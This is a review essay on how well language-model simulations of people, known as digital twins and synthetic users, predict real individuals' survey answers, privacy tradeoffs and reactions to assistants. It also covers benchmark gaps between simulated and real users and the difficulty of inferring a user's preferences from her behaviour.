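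A theory may still suit some people better than others. On the smart home questions, Fawaz and colleagues found that a plain description gave the best predictions for 38% of people, one based on bounded rationality for 24%, and one based on privacy calculus for 23%. One of the four kinds of description will often do best by chance, so they also chose the best kind for each person on some questions and tested it on others. Choosing this way didn't change accuracy when the personas came from earlier decisions, though few questions were left for testing. When the personas came only from attitudes, it improved accuracy in some of the surveys, including the one on biometric data.

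## Does a richer description make a simulated person answer like the real one?

The personas that best predicted privacy choices were based on people's own earlier decisions, so perhaps the usual scripts are too short. Digital twins can be used to test this, because their descriptions contain far more information than a developer would write about an invented shopper.

### What 85% accuracy means

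Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. A language model then read each interview and answered the survey as that person. In the first version of the study, the model's answers matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own two weeks later, according to Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*.

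This doesn't mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right. The figure is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's retest accuracy

Toubia and colleagues calculated the same ratio for their dataset, Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions and later repeated 88 of them. The simulated twins' accuracy was 71.72% and the participants' retest accuracy was 81.72%, a ratio of about 88%.

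Dividing by retest accuracy is reasonable, because nobody can predict the part of an answer that changes at random. But it can make weak predictions look strong. Random guesses on these questions score 59.17%, which is 72% of retest accuracy. The ratio can also exceed 100%. As with the repeated lottery choices, someone who gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85% of the time gives the same answer twice only about 75% of the time, so a twin that always gave her usual answer would have a ratio of 114%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) also points out that the reported 85% result covers questionnaires and tasks, not whether a twin could pass for the person in conversation.

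Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 survey questions:

| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
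| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, compared two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The most complete description closes about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as they agree with themselves. Length isn't the main factor, since the interview twins still scored 67.1% after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

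The self-written paragraph is the closest of these descriptions to a scripted persona. Simulations based on it matched people's real answers hardly better than assigning everyone the most common answer, even though the paragraphs had the advantage that people chose what to include about themselves.

### New studies for the same twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on questions further from their descriptions. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury sweaters, and gave the twins the same questions. This produced 164 outcomes to compare:

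| Description given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

For each outcome, the correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. It is slightly above zero even without any description of the person, mainly because some studies showed different people different versions of a question.

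The full record improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy, so it improved the ranking of people more than it brought the predictions closer to their actual answers.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins given the full record differed on average by 0.252 from their humans' answers, by 0.175 from those of a model given no description, and by 0.132 from those of a model given just the 14 demographic facts. So the other answers in the record changed the model's responses fairly little. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so testing them only on volunteers from one group is risky.

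One of the studies asked 1,200 people how much different kinds of online advertising would violate their privacy. Twins ranked the kinds in nearly the same order as people did, from no ads to ads based on tracking across websites. But the correlations between people's ratings and their own twins' ratings were close to zero. For ads chosen only to suit the page, people's average rating was 2.66, while every twin answered 1, meaning no violation. As in the privacy benchmarks, the models could predict which practices people dislike more, but not which people dislike them.

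Other attempts to get more out of the same kind of record have had little success. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.028. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) compared several ways of processing the full Twin-2K-500 transcript, and none beat simply giving the transcript to the model in both rounds of the survey.

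### The parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can be fairly accurate while knowing little about its human. They start from the item mean, the average human answer, and split the rest of each answer into three parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is how far above or below average someone's answers tend to be across questions. The person-by-item signal is the rest of their stable deviation, which is specific to one question. Noise is the part of an answer that would change if they answered again.

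Here is an invented example, in which a woman named Dana rates her willingness to share three kinds of data from 0 to 100:

| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, with a map app | 60 | +5 | −30 | +3 | 38 |
| Purchases, with a shop | 50 | +5 | +20 | −5 | 70 |
| Sleep records, with a fitness app | 40 | +5 | +10 | +2 | 57 |

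A persona that describes Dana as "slightly more willing to share data than most people" captures her overall willingness to share data. A model that used this description perfectly would predict 65, 55 and 45, and be off by 18 points on average. Predicting the average answer to each question would be off by about 20. Adding Dana's reactions to each specific question would reduce the error to 3. The general description is true, but the predictions based on it rank location as the data she is most willing to share, when it is the data she is least willing to share.

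With only one set of answers, a researcher can't tell Dana's −30 from noise. Asking again helps, because the noise on the two occasions should be unrelated. If s is the stable part of people's deviations and e is the noise, the correlation between their deviations on the two occasions is

r = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. On 49 repeated questions from Twin-2K-500, r was 0.612, so about 61% of the variance in deviations was stable. Ahn and colleagues then estimated how much of each part someone could predict from the person's earlier answer to the same question, and how much from the twin's answer:

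| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | Predictable from earlier answer | Predictable from twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The earlier answer can't predict all of the stable part because it is also noisy. The twin's 10% is much worse, and people's unpredictability doesn't explain it. More than half of what makes a person's answer unusual is a reaction to that particular question that is still present about four weeks later, and the twin misses nearly all of it.

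### Three checks for a persona

Ahn and colleagues' methods provide three checks for any claim that a simulation resembles particular people.

One useful baseline is the item mean, which predicts that each person will give the other participants' average answer to each question. It scored higher than the language models in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. In the mega-study, it scored 76.91 out of 100, compared with 75.80 for the best twins. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins in the same calculation and 88% in the original headline result.

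Unlike a twin, the rule needs real answers to the same question, so it is a poor replacement for a twin on a question nobody has asked before. It is still a fair test of whether the twin distinguishes between people. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, likewise concludes that low average error is not enough to show individualized behavior.

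The second check compares the twins' performance with the retest ceiling, which is the share of variance that stays stable when people answer the same questions again. On Twin-2K-500, after subtracting the item means, the twins' deviations accounted for 5.28% of the variance in people's deviations. Only 61.2% of that variance is stable, so no predictor could be expected to account for more, and the twins achieved about 9% of what was possible.

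The third check is to match each person with someone else's predictions. If the score stays the same, the individual descriptions contributed nothing. In the mega-study, the twins accounted for 4.44% of the variance when matched with the right people, and never more than 0.036% in 10,000 random reassignments. The twins therefore contain a small amount of real information about the people they simulate.

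Developers can't check an invented persona against a real person, but they could write scripts in the same style for a few hundred real users and test whether those scripts predict the users' choices better than the average choice does.

### Descriptions that cover the question

These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose best twins were clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Their twins also agreed more often with the people they simulated (73%) than with a simulation given no description (64%), whereas the mega-study twins were closer to the simulation without a description.

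The questions probably explain much of the difference. Interviews about people's lives and opinions often cover the same subjects as the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but participants had still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and for about four in ten they had said something the model could infer the answer from. For example, the model can guess that someone who mentions being a full-time student has no supervisor at work. The mega-study's questions about sweaters and streaming services were less related to the twins' descriptions.

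The Twin-2K-500 results fit this explanation. On ten questions about people's own support for various policies, the twins captured roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal, perhaps because the descriptions included political views. On 29 other questions they captured less than 1%, though people's answers were nearly as stable. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, so the questions may not account for the whole difference. But changing the model made little difference in the mega-study, and none of the alternatives, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better than the older GPT-4.1.

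The descriptions also contain information that the models don't use. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same Twin-2K-500 records. It accounted for 15.35% of the variance in deviations, about three times as much as the twins did. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other participants' answers to each question, which show how the records relate to those answers. A language model has to infer, for instance, whether an anxious person is more or less likely to buy phone insurance.

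Even with that advantage, records of this kind have limits. Peng and colleagues trained another statistical method on the full records and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, but the average correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. A developer who wants to know how someone would trade location for money should probably ask them about a few such trades before giving them another personality test.

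### More rational than their humans

Twins also make systematic mistakes about people in general, often because the language model has more factual knowledge, or answers more consistently, than the person it simulates. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of people answered correctly, compared with 98.8% of their twins.

Other questions required a judgment. One described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. In the Allais problem, which tests whether people choose consistently between lotteries, every twin picked the safer lottery in both versions, while people were split and their choices depended on the version.

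Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality. It matters when testing whether a persona's exchange rate depends on the wording or the default, because real people's rates often do. In the mega-study, 501 people chose between invented printers, televisions and phone plans. Adding a clearly inferior option produced the attraction effect in people but not in their twins. People didn't show the compromise effect overall, though those who spent longer on their choices did. The twins, if anything, moved away from the middle option.

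The results for defaults were stranger. The researchers gave 600 people and their twins two problems, one copied from a famous study of organ donation and one with a new version of a choice between energy suppliers:

| Problem | Default effect in people | Default effect in twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | Not detected | Strong |
| Green energy, new company names | Strong | Not detected |

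When the form made people organ donors unless they objected, 88% of the simulated twins stayed on the register, compared with 61% of the real people. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the original study and that the model reproduced its result. If so, a simulator's answers in well-known experiments may repeat published results, and testing it on them wouldn't show how it would respond to a new app.

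The energy problem also shows that predicting people's choices is different from predicting what changes them. The twins matched 69% of their humans' choices of supplier, the better of their two results, but missed the effect of the default. A company could use such twins to guess who would choose green energy and still be quite wrong about what would happen if it changed the default.

Twins can also exaggerate effects that do exist. Park and colleagues simulated five psychology experiments. With demographics alone, the simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9. The simulations predicted the relative sizes of the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to say how general this is.

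### Training on real answers

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on participants' earlier survey answers, and tested it on the new studies. The fine-tuned twins varied almost as much as people do, but their differences had less to do with the people they were supposed to represent. According to Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the typical spread of the model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the person-by-item signal it captured fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in deviations. Its average answers also got worse, with the typical gap between the model's item means and people's growing from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100.

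A fine-tuned model for Twin-2K-500 did even worse, falling from 5.67 points to 0.52. The reason is unclear because Toubia and colleagues don't describe the fine-tuning in detail.

Training a model on other people's answers to the same questions can make its simulations more accurate. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, this way and tested it on people who were not in the training data. When the model was given interviews and survey answers, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, above that of the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. When they trained it with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%, so the rich descriptions were still necessary.

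The improvement may not carry over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. It accounted for 7.57% of the variance in people's deviations in those studies, but only 0.73% in 40 studies it hadn't seen. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, accounted for 1.77% in the unseen studies. A developer can therefore expect fine-tuning to help most with decisions that already have plenty of data from real users, where simulated users are least needed.

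### What the twins gave up

Most of these studies asked about attitudes, not tradeoffs, but the split into parts has a consequence for tradeoffs too. Compare Dana's answers to two of the questions. Her person signal is the same in both, so it cancels out:

answer 1 − answer 2 = difference in item means + difference in person-by-item signals + difference in noise

The average person in the example is 10 points more willing to share location than purchases, while Dana is 32 points less willing. A model given only her person signal would predict the average person's 10-point difference for her. Only the person-by-item signal contains how her ranking of one good against another differs from the average person's, and the Twin-2K-500 twins captured a tenth of that signal. Ratings aren't prices, so this doesn't prove that a twin would be equally bad at predicting her exchange rate, but it is a reason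 to expect poor predictions.

One of the mega-study's experiments did measure tradeoffs. In it, 300 people and their twins rated how likely they would be to share 18 invented news articles, on a scale from 1 to 7. The articles varied in headline, source, political lean, type of content and number of likes, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature added to the rating. These are some of the average differences:

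| Change in the article | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on twins' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| More entertaining headline | +0.74 | +0.60 |
| 2,000 likes, up from 20 | +0.12 | +0.98 |

The extra likes made up for about a sixth of the loss from a duller headline among people, an effect of likes too small to distinguish from zero, but they more than made up for it among twins. People were split about evenly on the article with 2,000 likes, while 99% of twins preferred it. So the twins did weigh headlines against popularity, but they gave popularity roughly ten times as much weight relative to headlines as people did.

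The twins also described their own priorities wrongly. When asked how important each feature was, they put the number of likes last, although it had a large effect on their ratings. People were inconsistent about the source instead. They said it was important, but their ratings showed no clear preference for trustworthy sources over untrustworthy ones. A researcher who studied only the twins would have been wrong about which feature people are inconsistent on. The ratings measured only intentions to share, since nobody actually shared an article.

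The twins did slightly better on a test of how price affects demand. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would buy each of 40 products at randomly chosen prices. When people answered again, their average demand at each price was almost identical. The twins' demand fell as prices rose, as it should, except that demand for free products didn't fit the pattern. The test compared averages, so it doesn't show whether the twins could predict which people would pay more.

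Park and colleagues came closest to testing individual tradeoffs with real consequences. Their participants played five economic games for money, including the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the choices of twins with interviews and survey answers differed from their humans' choices by 0.29 on average. The error was 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Fine-tuning with the interviews and survey answers reduced the twins' error to 0.24, but mainly by making nearly all of them give the same answer.

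Two hours of conversation about someone's life helped the model predict her opinions, but not how much money she would give up for a stranger. Park and colleagues think interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. They suggest also asking people to divide imaginary sums between themselves and others, which would add some actual tradeoffs to the description.

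## What goes wrong when assistants tested on synthetic users meet real ones?

A digital twin that is wrong about its human produces a wrong survey answer, but an assistant that is wrong about its user gives her bad advice or remembers something false about her. Several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens when real people replace synthetic ones. If an assistant does worse with real people, the personas or conversations it practiced on may have been unrealistic, or an automated judge may have scored it too generously. Most of these studies control enough variables to suggest which explanation applies.

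### Reading a person's conversations

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides personalization into three stages. The assistant infers lasting facts about the user from past conversations, decides which of them matter for a new request, and writes an answer that uses them. The researchers collected human judgments at each stage, using 550 real conversations from 50 users.

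In the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B read people's conversations with ChatGPT and listed attributes of each user, such as being a Java developer. It did the same for synthetic users from three benchmarks, including PersonaLens. Three annotators then judged whether each of 1,983 attributes made sense given the conversation. They found an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations problematic.

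The same model extracted all the attributes and the same people judged them, so the conversations are the likely cause. Whoever writes a synthetic conversation usually has a user's preferences in mind and writes dialogue that expresses them. Real people mostly ask for help with something and don't explain why.

The most common fault was overgeneralization, which affected 53.9% of the 1,225 attributes that annotators had rejected or were unsure about. For example, the model inferred that a user "is learning French" from one translation request. Another 20.3% lacked evidence, and in 16.1% the model confused the task with the user, as when it credited a user with five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. GPT-5.4 sorted the faults into these categories. The percentages don't describe real conversations alone, because 357 of the attributes came from synthetic users.

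This stage was also the easiest to improve. Zhang, Liu and August trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' labels to flag unsupported attributes. It caught 93% of them, and 59% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4 with a revised prompt caught 97%, but only 46% of its flags were correct. In a test with 250 attributes, they sent the ones RoBERTa flagged back for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Some of the revised attributes may be less useful, though, because a model can make a claim acceptable by making it vaguer.

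### Deciding which facts matter

In the second stage, the three annotators and five language models labeled 3,969 pairs of an attribute and a request by whether the attribute should affect the answer in any way. Each annotator labeled about 20% of the pairs "yes", compared with 40–60% for the models. A sixth, smaller model, Qwen3-4B, labeled a user's creativity as relevant to how a mode differs from a scale in music theory, because the answer could mention creative processes.

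The attributes came from real users' conversations, so the gap can't come from a persona or a simulated conversation. The models judged relevance differently from people. They also agreed with each other more (average Cohen's kappa of 0.60) than people did (0.43), while agreement between models and people was only 0.30. A developer who used one model to check another's judgment would therefore see a lot of agreement and could easily mistake it for accuracy.

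The five models matched people's majority vote on whether an attribute was relevant 53–72% of the time. The reported scores imply that people found only about 18% of the test pairs relevant, so a model that ignored every attribute would have done better, matching the vote about 82% of the time.

Training on the human labels helped here too. Zhang, Liu and August used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-4B for matching the majority vote, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 87%. When it labeled an attribute relevant, people agreed 61% of the time, up from 27% before training. But the trained model missed about a third of the attributes people considered relevant, up from 6%.

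The human standard depends partly on who set it. After inspecting the answers from a seven-person pilot for this stage, the researchers removed two people whose share of yes and no answers was far from the others', then invited three whose agreement was moderate. The two they removed may have been careless, but they may also have wanted more or less personalization than the rest.

### Personalized answers that people didn't prefer

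In the third stage, the five models wrote a generic answer to each request and a personalized one that used only attributes most annotators had found relevant. People and models then rated the pairs from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). People rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
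|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

People's average rating is slightly above the neutral 3, so personalization helped a little overall, though it brought no improvement in most cases. All five models overstated the benefit. Llama overstated it most, but its ratings rose and fell most closely with people's. A judge like Llama could help a developer choose between two personalized answers but would be a poor guide to whether to personalize at all.

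Some of the inflation seems to come from answers that mention an attribute, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Several of the open-weight models rated such answers higher, while people hardly cared. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to rate such answers higher when judging (a correlation of 0.90, but across only five models).

Training did not solve this problem. Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated with them at only about 0.3, no better than the stronger untrained judges. But the people also agreed only modestly with each other, with an average correlation of 0.325 between annotators. If a fourth annotator agreed with the other three to the same extent, that person's ratings would correlate with their average at only about 0.44, not far above the best model judge's 0.38.

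The annotators also had to judge on a user's behalf, imagining from a list of attributes which answer that user would like. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

### A judge that knows the user

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, used records of users' own choices from a widely used AI assistant in China. They trained a reward model on cases where a user had asked for a new answer, assuming that the later answer was better. They then tested the model on 800 pairs of answers with a recorded user preference.

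The reward model picked the user's preferred answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the best general-purpose model. Adding a short profile of the user raised this to 81.9%. The profile covered the user's age, education, region, life stage, device type, experience with AI and way of giving feedback. Adding the profile helped mainly when the two answers differed in style.

Human annotators picked the preferred answer 82.7% of the time, which suggests that outsiders can often tell what a user would prefer. But the pairs had already passed human review, so unclear cases may have been less common than in ordinary use.

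Hong and colleagues then had seven assistants answer 1,000 requests with and without the user's profile. The reward model scored the answer written without the profile higher in 62.5% of comparisons when its own input left out the profile, and in 54.8% when its input included it. The answers were the same both times, so the drop came entirely from adding the profile to the reward model's input. Using a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of the drop, so most of the effect depended on having the right person's profile.

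The results also varied with how users tend to give feedback:

| User's feedback habits | Personalized answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light | 38.1% |

Silent and light users made up 65.6% of the benchmark, and the overall figure was 45.2%. It would have been 49.9% if each group had counted equally. Even if each persona is realistic, a developer who mostly invents users with strong opinions about every answer would conclude that personalization works better than it does for the quieter majority.

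Profiles were also less useful once a conversation was under way. The reward model rated the personalized answer higher 50.2% of the time without earlier dialogue and 41.2% with it. The user's earlier messages may already have contained the information the assistant needed.

The reward model predicted all of these preferences for personalized or generic answers, and nobody asked the users which they preferred. The researchers also started from conversations in which users had given negative feedback, so the results may not apply to satisfied users.

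### Real people in customer service tests

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with simulated users on τ-bench, an existing test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%.

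People and simulators had the same task instructions, so the difference came from how they conducted the conversation. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the agent made a mistake, simulators tended to redirect it politely, while people were more likely to complain.

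A more detailed persona made the simulated user less realistic overall. The researchers told GPT-5-mini, which played the user, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less excessively polite, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from the agent's success rates with people.

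The automated judges also disagreed with people. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people did, and scored the agent much higher for seeming human. τ-bench counts a conversation as successful if the agent leaves the shop's or airline's database in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 63.6% and 77.8% figures both come from this check, so they can be compared with each other, but they are poor measures of how many customers were satisfied.

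In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they based on how often the agent, an older model (GPT-4o), had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user.

| Tasks | Success with simulated user | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
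| Fourth-hardest level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages are close only because errors at different levels partly cancel out. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be chance, since the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed five times in a row, and it might have solved some on a sixth attempt with the same simulator. This selection can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

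The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between human and simulated results at each difficulty level was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Changing only the model that played the user could also raise the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

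Simulations can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with people. The user was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people, often because they misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. An assistant that has practiced only with users who follow their instructions precisely will have little experience recovering from such mistakes.

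All the human participants were acting out a customer's instructions, with no real order at stake, so they may have been more patient or less careful than people spending their own money.

### Do the best assistants stay the best?

Inflated success rates would matter less if tests on synthetic users still identified the better assistant. Neither customer service study can show whether they do, because each had real people use only one agent.

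Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared rankings of nine agents that build things like web apps, games and designs. They based the human ranking on about 1,000 real sessions per agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label whether users accepted, corrected or rejected the work. They then had six simulators replay 351 other real sessions with the same agents, and ranked the agents by the simulated users' reactions.

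They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The nine agents ranked differently with simulated users than with real ones. Of the 36 pairs of agents, the simulator that was best at ranking them put 30 in the same order as real users and 6 in the opposite order (τ = 0.67). The simulator that resembled people most closely overall did worse, with 26 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order (τ = 0.44). Some of the disagreement may be because the two rankings came from different sessions.

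Misrankings occur partly because simulated users can be equally pleased with unequal work. In a replay, a simulated user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Simulated users may also give up things that real ones insist on. One real user repeatedly asked for a payment card image in "HD 8k". The simulated user's profile correctly included this requirement, but the simulator dropped it and approved an image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, a much lower resolution.

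It can be hard to tell such a failure from a reasonable change of mind. In another replay, the real user had settled on a channel about alternate history, while the simulated one chose internet mysteries. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count this as a major departure from the user's goal, but the real user had picked the topic from an agent's suggestions and might have picked another from a different list.

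Simulated users can sound human without reacting as real people would. In a test for *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators tried to identify the session with the real user in each pair. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues changed simulated users' goals, the scoring methods they adapted from SWE-Together didn't detect the change. The evaluation methods they took from three earlier studies each caught only five or six of ten faults they had introduced. Their own method caught all ten, though they had developed it in response to these gaps.

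Some synthetic tests have predicted human rankings fairly well. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how assistants handle a user's emotions, rankings from two simulators correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking based on human comparisons. Each simulator favored the model it was built on, so developers shouldn't test a model on users played by that same model. The remaining disagreement involved only a few assistants. People seemed to rate phrases like "let's figure this out together" more highly than the simulators did.

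Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, had 45 people each cook with three AI assistants in a simulated kitchen and then rank the assistants they had used. The benchmark's automatic quality score put pairs of assistants in the same order as the participants 78.5% of the time, although the participants were playing a game and not cooking in their own kitchens. The simulated users responded to advice and interruptions much as people did, but they talked to the assistant far more often.

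Training can also make simulated users better judges. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations from *SimulatorArena* (2025), in which people worked with an assistant on math problems or documents and then rated it. Simulators trained to rate each turn matched those people's ratings better than simulators that were only prompted to rate, whatever the size of the model.

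## What does an assistant learn wrongly if it takes words, or choices, for the user's tradeoff?

An assistant that learns only from real users can still misread them. It has to use a record of what a user chose and said to infer how much privacy she would give up for a benefit. A small model with invented numbers shows how this inference can go wrong.

### One user, two defaults

Suppose the chance that a user shares her data is

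P(share) = s(benefit − w × risk + d)

Here s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), as in the logit model for accepting a discount. The weight w is her tradeoff, the amount of benefit that makes up for one unit of risk. The last term, d, is the effect of the default, which is +1 if the sharing box is already ticked and −1 if it is empty. In this example, the benefit is 2, the risk is 1 and w is 2.5.

Box ticked: s(2 − 2.5 + 1) = s(0.5), or about 62%

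Box empty: s(2 − 2.5 − 1) = s(−1.5), or about 18%

A persona with the same w but no default term shares 38% of the time whether or not the box is ticked. If a developer ticked the box in half of the tests, real users like this one would share 40% of the time overall. The persona's 38% would look very accurate, although the persona misses the effect of the box completely.

Suppose an assistant watches the real user, but its model of her leaves out d. If the box is always ticked, the assistant fits her 62% with 2 − w = 0.5 and infers that w is 1.5. If the box is always empty, it infers that w is 3.5.

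The wrong weight matters most when the assistant uses it for a new decision. Say another app offers twice the benefit at twice the risk, with no default. The user's own score is 4 − 5 = −1, so she would share 27% of the time. An assistant that inferred a w of 1.5 calculates 4 − 3 = +1 and predicts 73%. If it decides for her, it will share data she would probably have kept private. Watching her longer won't correct the mistake, because as long as the box stays ticked she will keep sharing 62% of the time, as the assistant predicts.

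The two inferred weights differ by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the Facebook default changed people's valuations but less than the starting gift card did. Experiments have therefore shown that such effects exist, but it is only a prediction that they would make an assistant misread a user's w.

### Why more behavior doesn't settle it

The obvious remedy is to watch the user under both defaults. The assistant could then average the two scores, 0.5 and −1.5, and recover the true w of 2.5. But averaging works only if the two defaults push equally hard in opposite directions, and the same two percentages also fit other users:

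| What the default does | w | d, box ticked | d, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings push her | 2.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Only a ticked box pushes her | 3.5 | +2 | 0 |
| Only an empty box pushes her | 1.5 | 0 | −2 |

Or she may not be biased at all. If she takes a ticked box as a sign that sharing is safe, she might put the risk at 0.6 when the box is ticked and 1.4 when it is empty. With a w of 2.5 and no d, these estimates give the same 62% and 18%.

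*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a general version of this problem arises even when an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, including any biases. Any reward function fits any behavior if the observer chooses the right planner, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the person wants.

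An observer can't work out what the user wants by preferring the simplest explanation of her behavior, as scientists often do with this kind of problem. One very simple explanation is that she wants exactly what she does, so she really does want to share more when the box is ticked. Another is that she wants nothing and acts out of habit, and a third is that she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. A short program can produce any of these from a record of her behavior, so a rule that favors simplicity will favor them too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that a sensible account of her wants and biases is more complicated than these, and their measure of simplicity depends somewhat on the programming language. But for any sensible account, there is another about equally simple in which all her wants are reversed, so even without that argument, simplicity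 isn't enough to identify what she wants.

People may still be able to know what others want, since they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice, and that these don't come from observation. An assistant needs such assumptions too. Answering a question is also behavior, so asking the user helps only if the assistant assumes something about how her answers relate to her wants.

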